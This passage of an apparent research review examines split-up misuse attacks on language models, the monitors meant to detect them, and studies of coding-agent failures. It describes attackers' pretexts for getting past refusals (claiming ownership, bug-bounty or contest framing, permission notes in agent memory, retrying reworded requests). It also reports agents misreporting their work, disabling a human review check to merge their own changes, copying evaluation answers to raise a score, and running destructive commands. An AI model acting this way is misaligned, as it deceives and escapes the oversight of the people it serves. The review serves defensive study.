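Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues also measured how much it helps to look at a user's requests together. They report AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier, scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but 0.60 on the pieces of divided questions. After training on examples of each, it scored 0.89 on the jailbreak prompts and 0.76 on the pieces.

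Their account-level monitor stores up to 30 of a user's most suspicious requests and shows them together to a language model. With Llama 3 70B as that model, the AUC rose from 0.71 when judging single requests to 0.86 when judging users. With the trained Llama Guard it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit depends on how well the model can reason about the requests together. The method also assumes the provider can trace all the requests to one user.

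False positives rose considerably when attackers mixed in harmless requests, partly because of which requests the monitor keeps. A developer who sends 400 requests will probably send a few that look suspicious, and a monitor that keeps only those discards the evidence in the developer's favour. In the arithmetic above, every request more typical of developers has a ratio below 1 and should lower the total.

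An alarm also has to come at the right time. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested monitors on 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones, all divided into steps and written out as simulated agent conversations. They counted a first alarm as timely if it came after the agent had committed to something harmful and no later than the action that achieved the attacker's goal. The table gives percentages of harmful conversations for four monitors that used the model Gemma 4, each raising false alarms on at most 10% of harmless conversations.

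| What the monitor reads and judges | Flagged at all | Timely first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One agent message at a time | 78 | 33 |
| Whole conversation, intent of the tasks together | 96 | 17 |
| Whole conversation, agent's current action | 94 | 43 |
| Quotes extracted from the conversation | 93 | 50 |

Monitors that read the whole conversation caught more attacks, but nearly all the mistimed alarms came too early, often at harmless preparatory steps. In practice, such monitors would interrupt people before there was good reason to. The figures for timely alarms are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose each alarm threshold after seeing the results. Fixing the thresholds in advance lowered these figures by about 12 percentage points on average.

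A monitor that read one agent message at a time still flagged 78% of these tasks (first row), which suggests that many of them were not well disguised. The agents often did something plainly harmful before they received the last piece of the task. A single model wrote all the conversations, so the results may not apply to real ones.

### Detection across accounts

Some attackers have already spread the pieces over different sessions, and they can also spread them over several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built such an attack to test a defence in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. A weaker model that could not solve any of a set of hard security exercises alone solved 36.7 to 40.0% of them when it supervised several GPT-5.2 agents, none of which knew the overall goal.

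Their monitor scores each new request for suspiciousness and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. If a group accumulates enough suspicious material, a language model reads the relevant conversations together. About 99% of requests never reach this slower step.

The researchers hid the attacks among ordinary coding and web conversations. An attack counted as caught if the monitor blocked any of its requests. With 10 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 81.1 to 87.2% of attacks and wrongly blocked something in 2.35 to 3.09% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught 75.0% of attacks and wrongly blocked something in 2.72% of harmless conversations. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and the standard one 55%, and each wrongly blocked something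 in 1.47% of harmless conversations.

The improvement is real but modest. In actual use, attackers are probably much rarer than 1 in 100, in which case even a false-positive rate of 1.47% would produce far more false alarms than correct detections. The experiment also treated all work on security exercises as forbidden, so in practice some of the "attackers" would be students.

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses no account data. Its detector compares the meaning of each request with that of earlier requests from all users. It caught more than 76% of malicious jobs, with a false-positive rate below 0.2%. The data included 250,625 harmless jobs divided by the same models that had divided the malicious ones, so the detector could not rely simply on recognising that a job had been divided. But the harmless jobs came from general collections of instructions and the malicious ones from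 safety tests, so it may have relied on differences in subject matter.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same lead researcher, supports that suspicion. The researchers collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of functionality that attackers needed for 91 programming tasks. They required each defence to block at most 1% of these requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Within those limits, TwinGate stopped no attacks, and the best of the other defences still let 97.6% succeed at the first attempt. TwinGate had not been trained on this kind of task, which may explain part of its failure, but defences built for the experiment also failed.

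The paper also proves that no defence can solve the problem from the requests alone. Suppose three requests arrive from three accounts, which could belong to one person who combines the answers or to three strangers who never meet. If the provider's records are the same in both cases, any monitor must treat them the same way. A hypothetical monitor with information about who would combine the answers could stop every attack without blocking any harmless requests.

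The proof applies only if attackers can use accounts that the provider cannot link to each other. Identity checks, or a cost for opening new accounts, would give the provider information that the requests don't contain, though honest users would lose some privacy and ease of access.

### Why developers divide their work too

Programmers divide work for practical reasons unrelated to concealment. A small function is easier to test than a large program, and a colleague can review a short change more carefully than a long one. Small changes also make it easier to find the cause when something breaks. Companies divide projects among people, who send their requests from different accounts.

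Using coding agents encourages dividing a job into separate requests. A developer may start a new session for each part of a project to keep the context short, and an agent may hand parts of its work to other agents that receive only the information they need. Many honest requests therefore arrive without any explanation of the larger purpose, as an attacker's would.

Dividing a job into smaller requests is weak evidence of malice, because ordinary developers do it too. Suppose 95% of attackers and 80% of developers divide their work. Seeing a user do so then multiplies the odds that they are an attacker by about 1.2. If there is one attacker for every 1,000 developers, the probability that the user is an attacker rises from 0.10% to 0.12%.

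In the experiment by Sun, Zhao and colleagues, the individual pieces of a harmful job also matched harmless requests. On tasks that the defences had not trained on, the median ratio of the block rate for attackers' requests to the block rate for matching harmless ones was 1.03. A ratio near 1 was expected because the researchers had rotated the attacker's role among equivalent requests. The result shows that the defences had no basis for telling attackers' requests from harmless ones when the two matched, but not how often the requests of real attackers and developers match.

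The combined effect of the requests is more informative than the fact that the job was divided, but models are not yet good at judging that effect. The same researchers asked a model with 35 billion parameters whether small sets of requests would complete a harmful task. The model's AUC was 0.758, and to catch every set that would, it had to wrongly flag 48.3% of the sets that would not.

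## What attackers' own logs and case reports show

Researchers wrote the attacks in the experiments described so far. Real attackers can try anything and stop once they have what they want, so they may frame their requests differently. The most direct record of what they type comes from Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco. In August 2026 it published an analysis of prompt logs it had recovered from attackers' computers.

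### How the logs came to light

Coding agents leave records of their sessions on the computers where they run. Talos collected such records from machines running tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, the attackers had exposed the files online by mistake. A log can contain both sides of a conversation, including refusals and what the attacker tried next.

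Talos recovered the attacker's instruction files but no conversation from an operation that stole passwords and keys from web servers. It did recover conversations from an operation that mined cryptocurrency on other people's machines, but nothing in them linked the AI to the mining tools. Finding an agent on an attacker's computer therefore doesn't prove that the agent built the attack.

Talos concludes that safeguards gave little protection and that most attackers got models to comply without elaborate techniques. It does not report how many logs, attackers or refused requests it based "most" on, and it chose the published cases to show the range of what it found.

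### How attackers framed their work

Claiming to own the target was one of the most common framings. One Portuguese-speaking operator told the model in some of their 64 sessions that they owned a website or server. The model then probed it for weaknesses and tried passwords.

Other attackers described their targets as part of a capture-the-flag contest or a bug bounty, a scheme in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. A Chinese-speaking operator described live services, including surveillance camera platforms, as contest targets. Over two sessions, the operator's agent took more than 4,200 actions and found a way to watch recordings without an account.

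Attackers also spread risky work over separate sessions and files. The most developed example is Hephaestus, a toolkit that divides an intrusion among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which is given the whole objective. Its instructions use neutral verbs instead of openly hostile ones. Talos found little or no sign that models resisted, but we can't tell whether the division or the wording was responsible. Talos also points out that such tools can run on local models with no safeguards.

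A fraud operator avoided repeating the claim of permission by saving it in the agent's memory, a set of notes that some agents carry over into new sessions. The operator wrote that they were a penetration tester, that every target had prior approval and that the model should not refuse.

The operation that stole passwords and keys had a different kind of standing permission, a settings file that approved 121 command patterns in advance. The harness runs commands that match these patterns without asking the user. The file contains nothing meant to persuade the model, and ordinary developers use the same setting to avoid interruptions, so it is better evidence of automation than of a jailbreak.

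### An objection that came after the tool

One attacker, who seemed to know little programming, asked a model for software to carry out distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic from many machines at once. The attacker said the software was for testing protection they had developed for a home network. The model asked about the target, accepted the answer and wrote the software.

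The attacker then returned with what looked like ordinary bug reports, saying that machines weren't connecting properly and the program file was too big. The debugging revealed that the machines were Android televisions. The model began to object when the attacker wanted the authentication removed, probably because so many devices were connecting. The attacker replied that they were all virtual machines, and that the range of addresses was only meant to make the traffic realistic. The model kept objecting, but it had already delivered the basic tool.

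Much of the difficulty was that the nearly 2,000 televisions came up only after the software existed. Someone testing a home network might well want a traffic generator, though they would not need that many televisions. Talos notes that the attacker had been referring to the tests as attacks, which gave the model some earlier warning.

The late objections were still somewhat useful, because the attacker could not maintain the software alone and had to argue for each repair. The log also doesn't show that the attacker used the model's software to take over the televisions. Talos thought the attacker already seemed to control them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* gives the impression that the software was responsible, because it describes the attacker as building the software and "eventually" controlling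 the televisions.

### One claim about a mailing list

Another set of logs covers five sessions in which a model built and ran a bulk email platform. The operator described this as "list cleaning", but the system sent real emails to old addresses, some apparently from other companies' data, and treated each successful delivery as proof that the address was active. The emails were disguised as routine account notices from a site called Tubely.

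The model's first answer on legality was sound. It distinguished cleaning a company's own subscriber list from emailing people in unrelated datasets. Shoppers in one dataset had never signed up to Tubely, so an email about their "account" would mislead them, and the model called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When the operator disputed the law, the model conceded some points but kept its main objection, noting that US law forbids deceptive headers in commercial email.

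Then the operator said that Tubely once had about 50 million people. The model reversed itself, now describing the recipients as Tubely users and the subject lines as completely accurate, and concluded that "the ethical question evaporates".

The claim was relevant because an email about an account is honest if the recipient has one. But even if Tubely once had 50 million users, these addresses might not have been theirs, and the datasets had the names of other businesses. The model suggested that staff had simply picked those names to label batches of exported data. The operator had never said this, and elsewhere described the datasets as separate audiences. Talos also found reports from 2009 to 2011 that Tubely harvested its members' address books and sent invitations to people who had never joined.

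This resembles the self-jailbreaking that Yong and Bach found in reasoning models, except that here the user supplied most of the excuse and the model supplied the rest. Yong and Bach could replace an excuse and measure what changed, which isn't possible with a log. The log therefore doesn't show whether the claim led the model to continue the half-built project, or whether the model would have continued anyway and wrote the explanation to fit.

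Many of the operator's other messages, such as an instruction to find out exactly what was wrong, could have come from any impatient developer. The project also had problems familiar to developers. Its emails failed a standard authentication check throughout the recorded period, and the model spent a substantial part of the sessions fixing faults that its earlier changes had introduced.

### Refusals in the same logs

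The cases Talos describes include many refusals, although its summary stresses how little the safeguards achieved. Some users who said they were hunting bug bounties seemed to be either beginners or malicious, and the model often demanded that they prove they were authorised, for example with a link to the bounty programme or a written scope. In one case it agreed to confirm flaws by reading data but refused to change anything on a live system. At other times it complied once the user simply repeated that the work was for a bug bounty.

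The model was also inconsistent with the Portuguese-speaking operator. It refused to run someone else's exploit against a live website without written authorisation, and it recognised and refused a request for a fake human-resources form meant to collect passwords. In other sessions, a brief claim of ownership was enough for it to comply.

A refusal also did not necessarily protect the victim. One model's refusals only delayed a Spanish-speaking operator, who spent a long time trying to get it to look for flaws in an app on the messaging service Telegram, then switched to a model without safeguards, which complied. In at least one case, the resulting agent copied an app's database of more than 1,300 users.

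### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

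The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were using it for defensive testing. Anthropic calls this role-play "the key". The operators also built a framework around Claude Code that split each attack into technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. Because the campaign used both methods, we cannot tell from its success how much the false identity contributed.

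Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second. People chose the targets and approved the major steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to exploitation. The percentages do not measure how often the attacks worked. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, for instance by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

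The activity eventually triggered detection because it was sustained. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying the affected organisations. It published none of the usual indicators of compromise, the network addresses and file signatures that would let other security teams look for the same attackers. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the account on trust.

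### Other company reports

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes similar pretexts used on Gemini. An attacker linked to China asked Gemini to identify weaknesses in a system that was already compromised, and Gemini declined. The attacker then presented the work as a capture-the-flag exercise and got information that could help exploit the system. Google reports that the attacker kept using this pretext for several weeks. An Iranian state group that met refusals while developing malware posed as a student working on a final project or as someone writing a paper on cybersecurity. Google gives no success rate for either pretext.

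In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) added a case in which attackers told the model to act as a senior security auditor. It also observed that attackers mostly use language models as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting. The group has since shifted its emphasis towards automation. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a Google case in which one attacker used a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of instruction files to plan and run a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. The November edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) opens by describing how attackers are moving beyond basic prompting to autonomous groups of agents.

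Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a case outside hacking in which an operator used neutral wording. The Russian-speaking operator, in the Central African Republic, used Claude to score a radio station's staff, partly on their politics. When Claude flagged the political weighting, the operator gave the weighting a neutral label and kept the scoring. The operator also asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would target them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to attributing the material to anonymous sources.

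The same report found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, which Anthropic says have safeguards that greatly limit harmful hacking. Those safeguards may be the reason. But Fable 5 came out in June, so attackers had less than three months to use it, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it noticed.

Some attackers used Claude through API keys (the credentials that connect software to a model) stolen from Anthropic's customers. One French-speaking hacktivist rotated stolen keys so that the attack traffic blended in with the owners' traffic. This makes attacks harder to detect with the account-level monitors that Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested, because one account's history then contains both an attack and the customer's legitimate work.

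Attackers also switch between different companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number who appeared to use several models, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) repeats the point. Each company sees only its own part of such an operation, so when its records show a refusal, the attacker may still have succeeded with another company's model. OpenAI's reports otherwise add little about coding agents. The case studies in the full February report, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), are mainly about scams and covert influence campaigns.

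*Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes research by the security company Cato Networks on someone using the name Trim, who posted a tutorial on bypassing Claude's safeguards in March 2026. By June, Trim was advertising a commercial tool that combined Claude Opus 4.8, the Chinese model GLM-5 and 14 conventional scanning programs. One method in the tutorial was to establish a professional identity before making the harmful request. Another was to soften a refused request and retry it in a new session. Trim claimed that this second method worked 90% of the time, but this is the least reliable figure in this section because Trim had a product to sell.

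Trim published no trials to support the 90% figure, and retrying raises a success rate even if the new wording has no effect. The tutorial also recommended other models for when Claude kept refusing, which suggests that Claude sometimes did.

### When the claim is true

Google notes that the contest prompts would have been harmless coming from a real contestant. Talos found a workspace that seemed to belong to an honest user. Its instruction file covered a real bounty programme and listed the systems the researcher could test, the ones that were off limits and the payment for each class of flaw. The model assisted throughout and helped produce more than 40 catalogued findings. In other cases Talos could not determine whether a client had really hired the tester, even with the logs, and a model in the middle of such a session usually has less information than Talos had.

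Even proof of a user's status would not always show how they will use a model's answer. Anthropic described one attacker who claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. Two operators in a separate espionage group were undergraduates, so they could have truthfully told a model that they were students.

### What the cases leave out

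All these attackers either exposed their own files or did something that a company noticed. The cases leave out careful attackers, as well as most people who gave up after a refusal, who had little to expose.

Published cases can make a framing look far more reliable than it is. Suppose 1,000 attackers falsely claim to own a server, and models refuse 900 of them. The other 100 go on to build tools over long sessions, and investigators find 20 of them. The claim would have worked in all 20 known cases, even though it failed nine times in ten overall. The true failure rate could be much lower, but we can't calculate it from published cases because nobody has counted the refused attempts.

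*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers the largest sample, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 80% had misused Claude Code. The sample includes no legitimate users, so it cannot show how likely a Claude Code user is to be an attacker. The 80% may also be inflated, because the researchers chose accounts with enough detail to classify the attacker's techniques, and an agent that runs commands probably leaves more detail than a chatbot that gives advice.

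They also report that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may account for part of the rise. Anthropic says the case studies in its September report are the most notable and novel it has found and aren't typical misuse.

Cisco and Anthropic also benefit commercially if attacks that use AI seem serious. Cisco sells security products, and Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that companies should not trust the models' safeguards and should build their own. Anthropic's espionage report urges security teams to adopt AI for defence, and the broadcaster WDBO noted that Anthropic was planning a share offering when it published the September report.

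Still, Anthropic and Talos both disclosed details that went against their own interests. Anthropic admitted that its model had carried out much of an espionage campaign and had made up some of the results. Talos included refusals that weaken its headline claim. These admissions make the individual events fairly believable, but the broad statements about how well safeguards work deserve more caution.

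### Permission claims in the field and the laboratory

Plain claims of permission seem to work for attackers, whereas Mouzouni detected no effect from sentences about authority. These findings don't conflict, because they come from different measurements. The Wharton persuasion experiment falls somewhere between the two.

| | Mouzouni | Wharton experiment | Attackers' logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Authority, or a security tester's role | A famous expert is asking | The user owns the target or has permission |
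| Task | An ordinary programming exercise | Help making a regulated drug | Hacking tools and live attacks |
| What counted | Signs of looking for a planted backdoor | Full or partial compliance | Compliance as investigators described it |
| Comparison without the claim | Yes | Yes | No |

An ownership claim, if true, makes a request to test a server for weaknesses legitimate, because such testing is routine work for the server's owner and usually a crime for a stranger. A model that believes a false ownership claim is applying a reasonable rule to a false fact. The other two claims don't justify the request in this way, since a famous name doesn't make a drug recipe any safer and a tester's role gives an agent little reason to look for a backdoor while it writes a sorting function. Neither experiment tested ownership claims, which are the kind attackers rely on most.

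The numbers could be consistent even if the claims were similar, because Mouzouni's experiment could have missed a modest effect. An attacker can repeat or reword a request or try another model, so a claim that helped only one time in ten could still produce many successful cases for investigators to find.

The best evidence from real attacks that the claims themselves matter comes from conversations in which a model refused and then helped. Gemini refused at first but helped after the attacker mentioned a contest, and the model in the mailing-list case switched to helping right after the statement about Tubely's users. The timing makes the new claim a likely cause. But each attacker had also tried again with different wording, which could also explain the change, and investigators are more likely to report a striking reversal than a claim that changed nothing.

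The contest label also had a large effect on Claude Sonnet 4 in Mouzouni's experiment, where it prompted the agent to search for something nobody had asked it to find. With Gemini, the label overcame a refusal. Neither result confirms the other, because the label may work in two different ways.

A direct test would give models the same security request with and without an unverified claim of ownership, and record both the first answer and the answer after the user insists. Some trials should include files that contradict the claim, as the dataset names did in the mailing-list case, to see whether the model notices. Talos could start with the logs it already has, by counting how often users claimed permission after a refusal and recording what the model did next.

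## What ordinary developer sessions show

Records of ordinary developer sessions are easier to find than attackers' logs, which investigators usually get by luck or because a company noticed an attack. Some developers publish their session records alongside their code. Nobody in these sessions is trying to cause harm, but agents still disobey instructions, claim to have done work they haven't, and occasionally delete things people needed.

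### How developers use coding agents

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, the shared folders that hold a project's code and history. About 12,200 took place in a code editor such as Cursor, and the rest on the command line, a text window in which tools such as Claude Code run. Most sessions were short, with a median of three developer messages in editors and five on the command line.

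Developers rarely describe a whole task at the start, according to an earlier analysis of 11,579 editor sessions that Tang and colleagues cite. They ask for something, look at the result and refine the request. For example, a developer who wants separate pages to click through might ask for "pagination" and get a page that keeps loading more items as the reader scrolls.

Developers often correct agents. SWE-chat is a public dataset that also supplied part of the 20,574. In about 6,000 command-line sessions from it, users pushed back against the agent's output in 41% of turns and interrupted it in 5% of interactions. Of the code that agents wrote, 44% remained in the final commits (saved versions of a project). Developers also change their minds once they see something working, so the discarded code wasn't necessarily bad.

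### Failures that developers complained about

Tang and colleagues counted a failure only if the developer visibly objected to it or corrected it. They used GPT-5.4 to list such episodes in each session, with quotations as evidence. When they inspected 100 of the results, they found that the model sometimes flagged behaviour as a failure even though the developer had accepted it. It also attributed faults to agents that no one could establish from the log alone. They therefore had the model check every episode against the quotations given for it, which cut the list from 29,896 to 16,118.

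Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine. The table gives the percentage of episodes that involved each kind of failure. The columns add up to more than 100% because an episode can involve several kinds.

| Failure | All | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3 | 32.3 | 49.5 |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0 | 28.4 | 24.3 |
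| Misreported its own work | 22.6 | 20.4 | 26.7 |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8 | 22.9 | 8.5 |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6 | 12.8 | 9.3 |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2 | 11.5 | 7.8 |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.9 | 2.1 | 4.3 |

The instructions that agents broke ranged from trivial to serious. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop. Others turned a small database change into a full migration, or ran destructive commands without permission. When agents misreported their work, they usually claimed success too early, for example by announcing that an upload or a test had succeeded when the next message showed that it hadn't.

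In 90.5% of episodes, these failures only wasted the developer's time and reduced their trust. Another 8.4% did damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes (0.07%) did damage that was hard to reverse. In one case, an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted the developer's uncommitted work. The count of 11 is uncertain because GPT-5.4 also assigned the severity labels, which matched the experts' labels in only 64% of a sample of 100 episodes.

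The logs show a resolution in only 9.3% of episodes. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back, and in 3.0% it corrected itself. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that safety currently depends on developers' oversight. That may be true, but the low rate of self-correction follows largely from how they defined a failure. If an agent fixes its own mistake before anyone complains, the episode will usually not be in the data.

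### Editors and the command line

Failures were more frequent in editors, at 0.132 per developer message, than on the command line, at 0.051. Broken instructions made up a larger share of failures on the command line, but multiplying the shares by the failure rates gives roughly 2.5 broken instructions per 100 messages there and 4.3 in editors. However, people tend to delegate bigger jobs on the command line, so one message there may lead to much more work.

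Damage also spread further on the command line. Of the damaging episodes there, 39% affected more than the code and the local setup, compared with 14% in editors. In some of these command-line episodes, the agent committed work to the wrong branch or deployed the wrong page to a live site. The two groups of sessions used different agents for different tasks, so we can't attribute these differences to the command line itself.

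Between February 2025 and April 2026, failures per message declined, but a growing share of failures involved agents breaking instructions or misreporting. Because failures declined overall, this doesn't necessarily mean that agents misreported more often. The rise in misreporting's share was also not statistically significant within editors or within the command line, so part of it may come from developers' move to the command line.

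A session was more likely to have at least one failure if the previous session in the same repository had one (51.9%) than if it had none (33.6%). An unfixed problem may have carried over, but a difficult project or a demanding developer would produce the same pattern.

### Weakened checks and overstated success

A method that relies on complaints misses whatever the developer didn't notice. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites an August 2026 study by the research organisation Transluce that avoids this limitation. Transluce's researchers compared what agents claimed and did with the evidence in the transcripts of 8,600 sessions, drawn from SWE-chat and their own internal use. They used a model as a judge to look for two behaviours, with a separate rubric, or written set of rules, for each.

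- **Overselling** means giving the user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence supports. The judge collects the agent's claims about what it did or verified, then looks for the matching action or output. A claim doesn't count if the agent names the specific gap, for instance by saying that it could not test the page in a browser.
- **Monitor evasion** means weakening a check on the agent's own work. The judge identifies a check that applied, such as a required review, and looks for an act that disabled, skipped or gamed it. The case doesn't count if the user knowingly authorised the bypass, but it does count if the agent merely disclosed it.

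A case counted as severe if it had serious consequences or if the conduct was flagrant. In one severe case, a project required a human review before anyone could merge changes into its main version. The agent removed the requirement, merged its own changes and put the requirement back. In another, a faulty tool returned sixteen empty answers to questions meant for the user. The agent made up a choice for each question and recorded these as the user's decisions. The user noticed and the record was reversed, so this case did little damage and counted as severe only because the conduct was flagrant.

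Claude Opus 5 applied the rubrics. For every case it called severe, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the best argument that the behaviour was absent and then decided whether to overturn the verdict. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubrics. GPT-5.6 Sol's check removes false alarms, which matter a great deal when the behaviour is rare. If 1% of sessions contain severe evasion, and a judge catches all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will report a rate of about 2%, and about half of its cases will be false. GPT-5.6 Sol did not look for severe cases that Claude Opus 5 had missed.

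After these checks, 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions contained severe monitor evasion and 1.8% contained severe overselling. Nearly half of the severe evasion cases came from one user, whose projects had unusually detailed review rules and so gave agents more rules to break. Without that user's cases, the evasion rate would be around 1%. Agents can only evade checks in sessions that have them, so the rate also depends partly on how many developers set up checks.

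The researchers warn against using the results to compare models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. A model that people trust with harder jobs or review more strictly would look worse for that reason alone.

### A collection of public complaints

A larger set of incidents comes from public complaints. *Reward Hacking in the Wild* gathers 3,607 reports posted on GitHub, Hacker News, LessWrong and X between January 2025 and June 2026. Its announcement, *Your AIs don't do what you want, this is really bad*, gives only "over three thousand" examples as the total. The detailed figures are second-hand, taken from *3,607 Reasons to Review Your Codex CLI Configuration*, a blog post about setting up OpenAI's coding agent.

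A language model sorted the reports into fourteen categories, and a report can be in more than one. The largest category was overeagerness (43.4%), in which the agent does the task but also does things it had no permission to do. A catch-all for other departures from what the user wanted was nearly as large (43.1%). Destructive actions made up 17.2%, agreeing with users' mistaken premises 9.1% and unauthorised access 6.6%. Tampering with tests, which the experiments in earlier sections studied closely, made up only 1.2%.

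Of the incidents, 40.7% were negligible, 38.1% were minor and recoverable, 17.1% took substantial effort to recover from, and 3.4% did severe or irreversible harm. The last figure is nearly fifty times the 0.07% of episodes in which Tang and colleagues found hard-to-reverse damage. The two severity scales differ, but much of the gap probably arises because people post about failures like a deleted database and rarely about minor misunderstandings.

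The collection can't show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many sessions produced the 3,607 reports. It also includes agents that don't write code, and its compilers did not verify every report. The evaluation organisation METR applies a stricter test in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention. Of these, 25 involved both overreach and some form of deception.

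### Pressure to raise a score

Logs and complaints rarely show what would have happened if the developer had asked differently, so finding out requires an experiment. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied a common way of supervising an agent, in which the user watches one number and keeps asking the agent to improve it.

The agents had to build programs that predict things such as the price of a house. Each task had training data, a public evaluation set whose answers were in the agent's workspace, and a private evaluation set that the agent could not see. After each of up to 30 rounds, the user reported the public score and asked for a better one. An agent could raise that score by copying the public answers or training on them, but its program would be no better at predicting anything else.

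In a small trial with census data, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 took such a shortcut in all ten runs. Public accuracy reached 100%, while private accuracy stayed near 81%. In the main experiment, 13 models each attempted 34 tasks three times. Agents took shortcuts in 403 of the 1,326 runs, or 30%. (The conclusion gives 462, but the paper's rates for each model family fit 403.) GPT models took shortcuts in 61.0% of runs and Claude models in 27.3%, while Llama 3.3 70B never did.

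GPT-5.4 also judged which runs involved a shortcut, though it was one of the models most prone to taking them. Human annotators checked a sample of 214 rounds and agreed with it on 197. It missed 15 shortcuts and wrongly flagged two, so the true rate may be somewhat higher than 30%.

The researchers measured the effect of pressure by changing the tone of the user's messages. They ran each of four models once on each of three tasks, so each row of the table covers 12 runs.

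| Pressure | Style of message | Runs with a shortcut by round 5 | Average round of first shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Praise and a polite request | 3 | 19.67 |
| Medium | Told to beat the best score | 7 | 8.17 |
| High | Urgent demands | 9 | 4.08 |
| Very high | Swearing and insults | 5 | 12.17 |

The difference between low and high pressure is probably real, though 12 runs per row is very few. The apparent recovery when the user swore could easily be due to chance. Harsher messages did not improve the work either, since performance on the private data was best under low pressure.

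This seems to conflict with Ozer and Nti's finding that pressure had no reliable effect on cheating, but they used a different kind of pressure. They threatened the agent or told it that it had failed repeatedly. Here, the user kept demanding a higher number, and the shortcut was the surest way to supply one.

Explicit instructions mattered more than tone. All 12 runs with the standard prompt included a shortcut. Describing the public answers as held-out test data reduced this to 9, and forbidding their use for training, tuning or prediction reduced it to 1. Under the weaker wording, Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned that it should not train on the answers, then copied them into its submission. General appeals may be less effective, as a model asked not to cheat still cheated 80% of the time in a 2025 METR test that Rogero reproduces.

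Chen, Lau and colleagues also found that more capable models took shortcuts more often, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds. The Llama models rarely took shortcuts, so differences between model families could explain part of the correlation. Rogero's review describes the wider evidence on capability as mixed.

### Instructions that conflict with trained values

An agent can also depart from its instructions because training taught it to prefer something else. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models standing instructions that favoured one value over another, then sent 12 coding requests in a row. In one version, the instructions told the agent to write account passwords directly into the code to make testing easier, while comments in the code, some in the name of a security reviewer, argued against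 this. Another version reversed the conflict, with instructions to keep passwords out of the code and comments arguing for convenience.

GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 increasingly violated the convenience instruction but mostly followed the security one. In a payment service where the instructions put speed ahead of security checks, GPT-5 mini went from never violating the instruction to violating it in every run by the ninth request. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, sometimes exported user records without anonymising them, against its instructions, when the comments included complaints that anonymising had made predictions less accurate.

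Trained values could plausibly explain the asymmetry, but the comments did more than appeal to values. The strongest were worded as mandatory notices from the company's lawyers, so an agent could reasonably conclude that the policy had changed. Saebo and colleagues acknowledge that their causal analysis is limited. They ran each version only ten times per model.

An agent that declines to put passwords in code when told to is ignoring an explicit instruction, even if many developers would be glad it did. Such conflicts seem to cause a small share of the problems in everyday sessions. Tang and colleagues attributed only 2.4% of their episodes to an agent following its defaults, such as its idea of best practice, instead of what the developer had said.

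### Failures missing from the records

Developers don't complain about some failures because the work looks finished. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, checked how agents worked as well as whether they completed the task. Agents failed to read files they needed, or misread them, in 21.7 to 33.3% of code-writing cases. They made unintended changes to code in up to 59.3% of cases. Tests of the final result did not reveal these problems, and a busy developer might miss them too.

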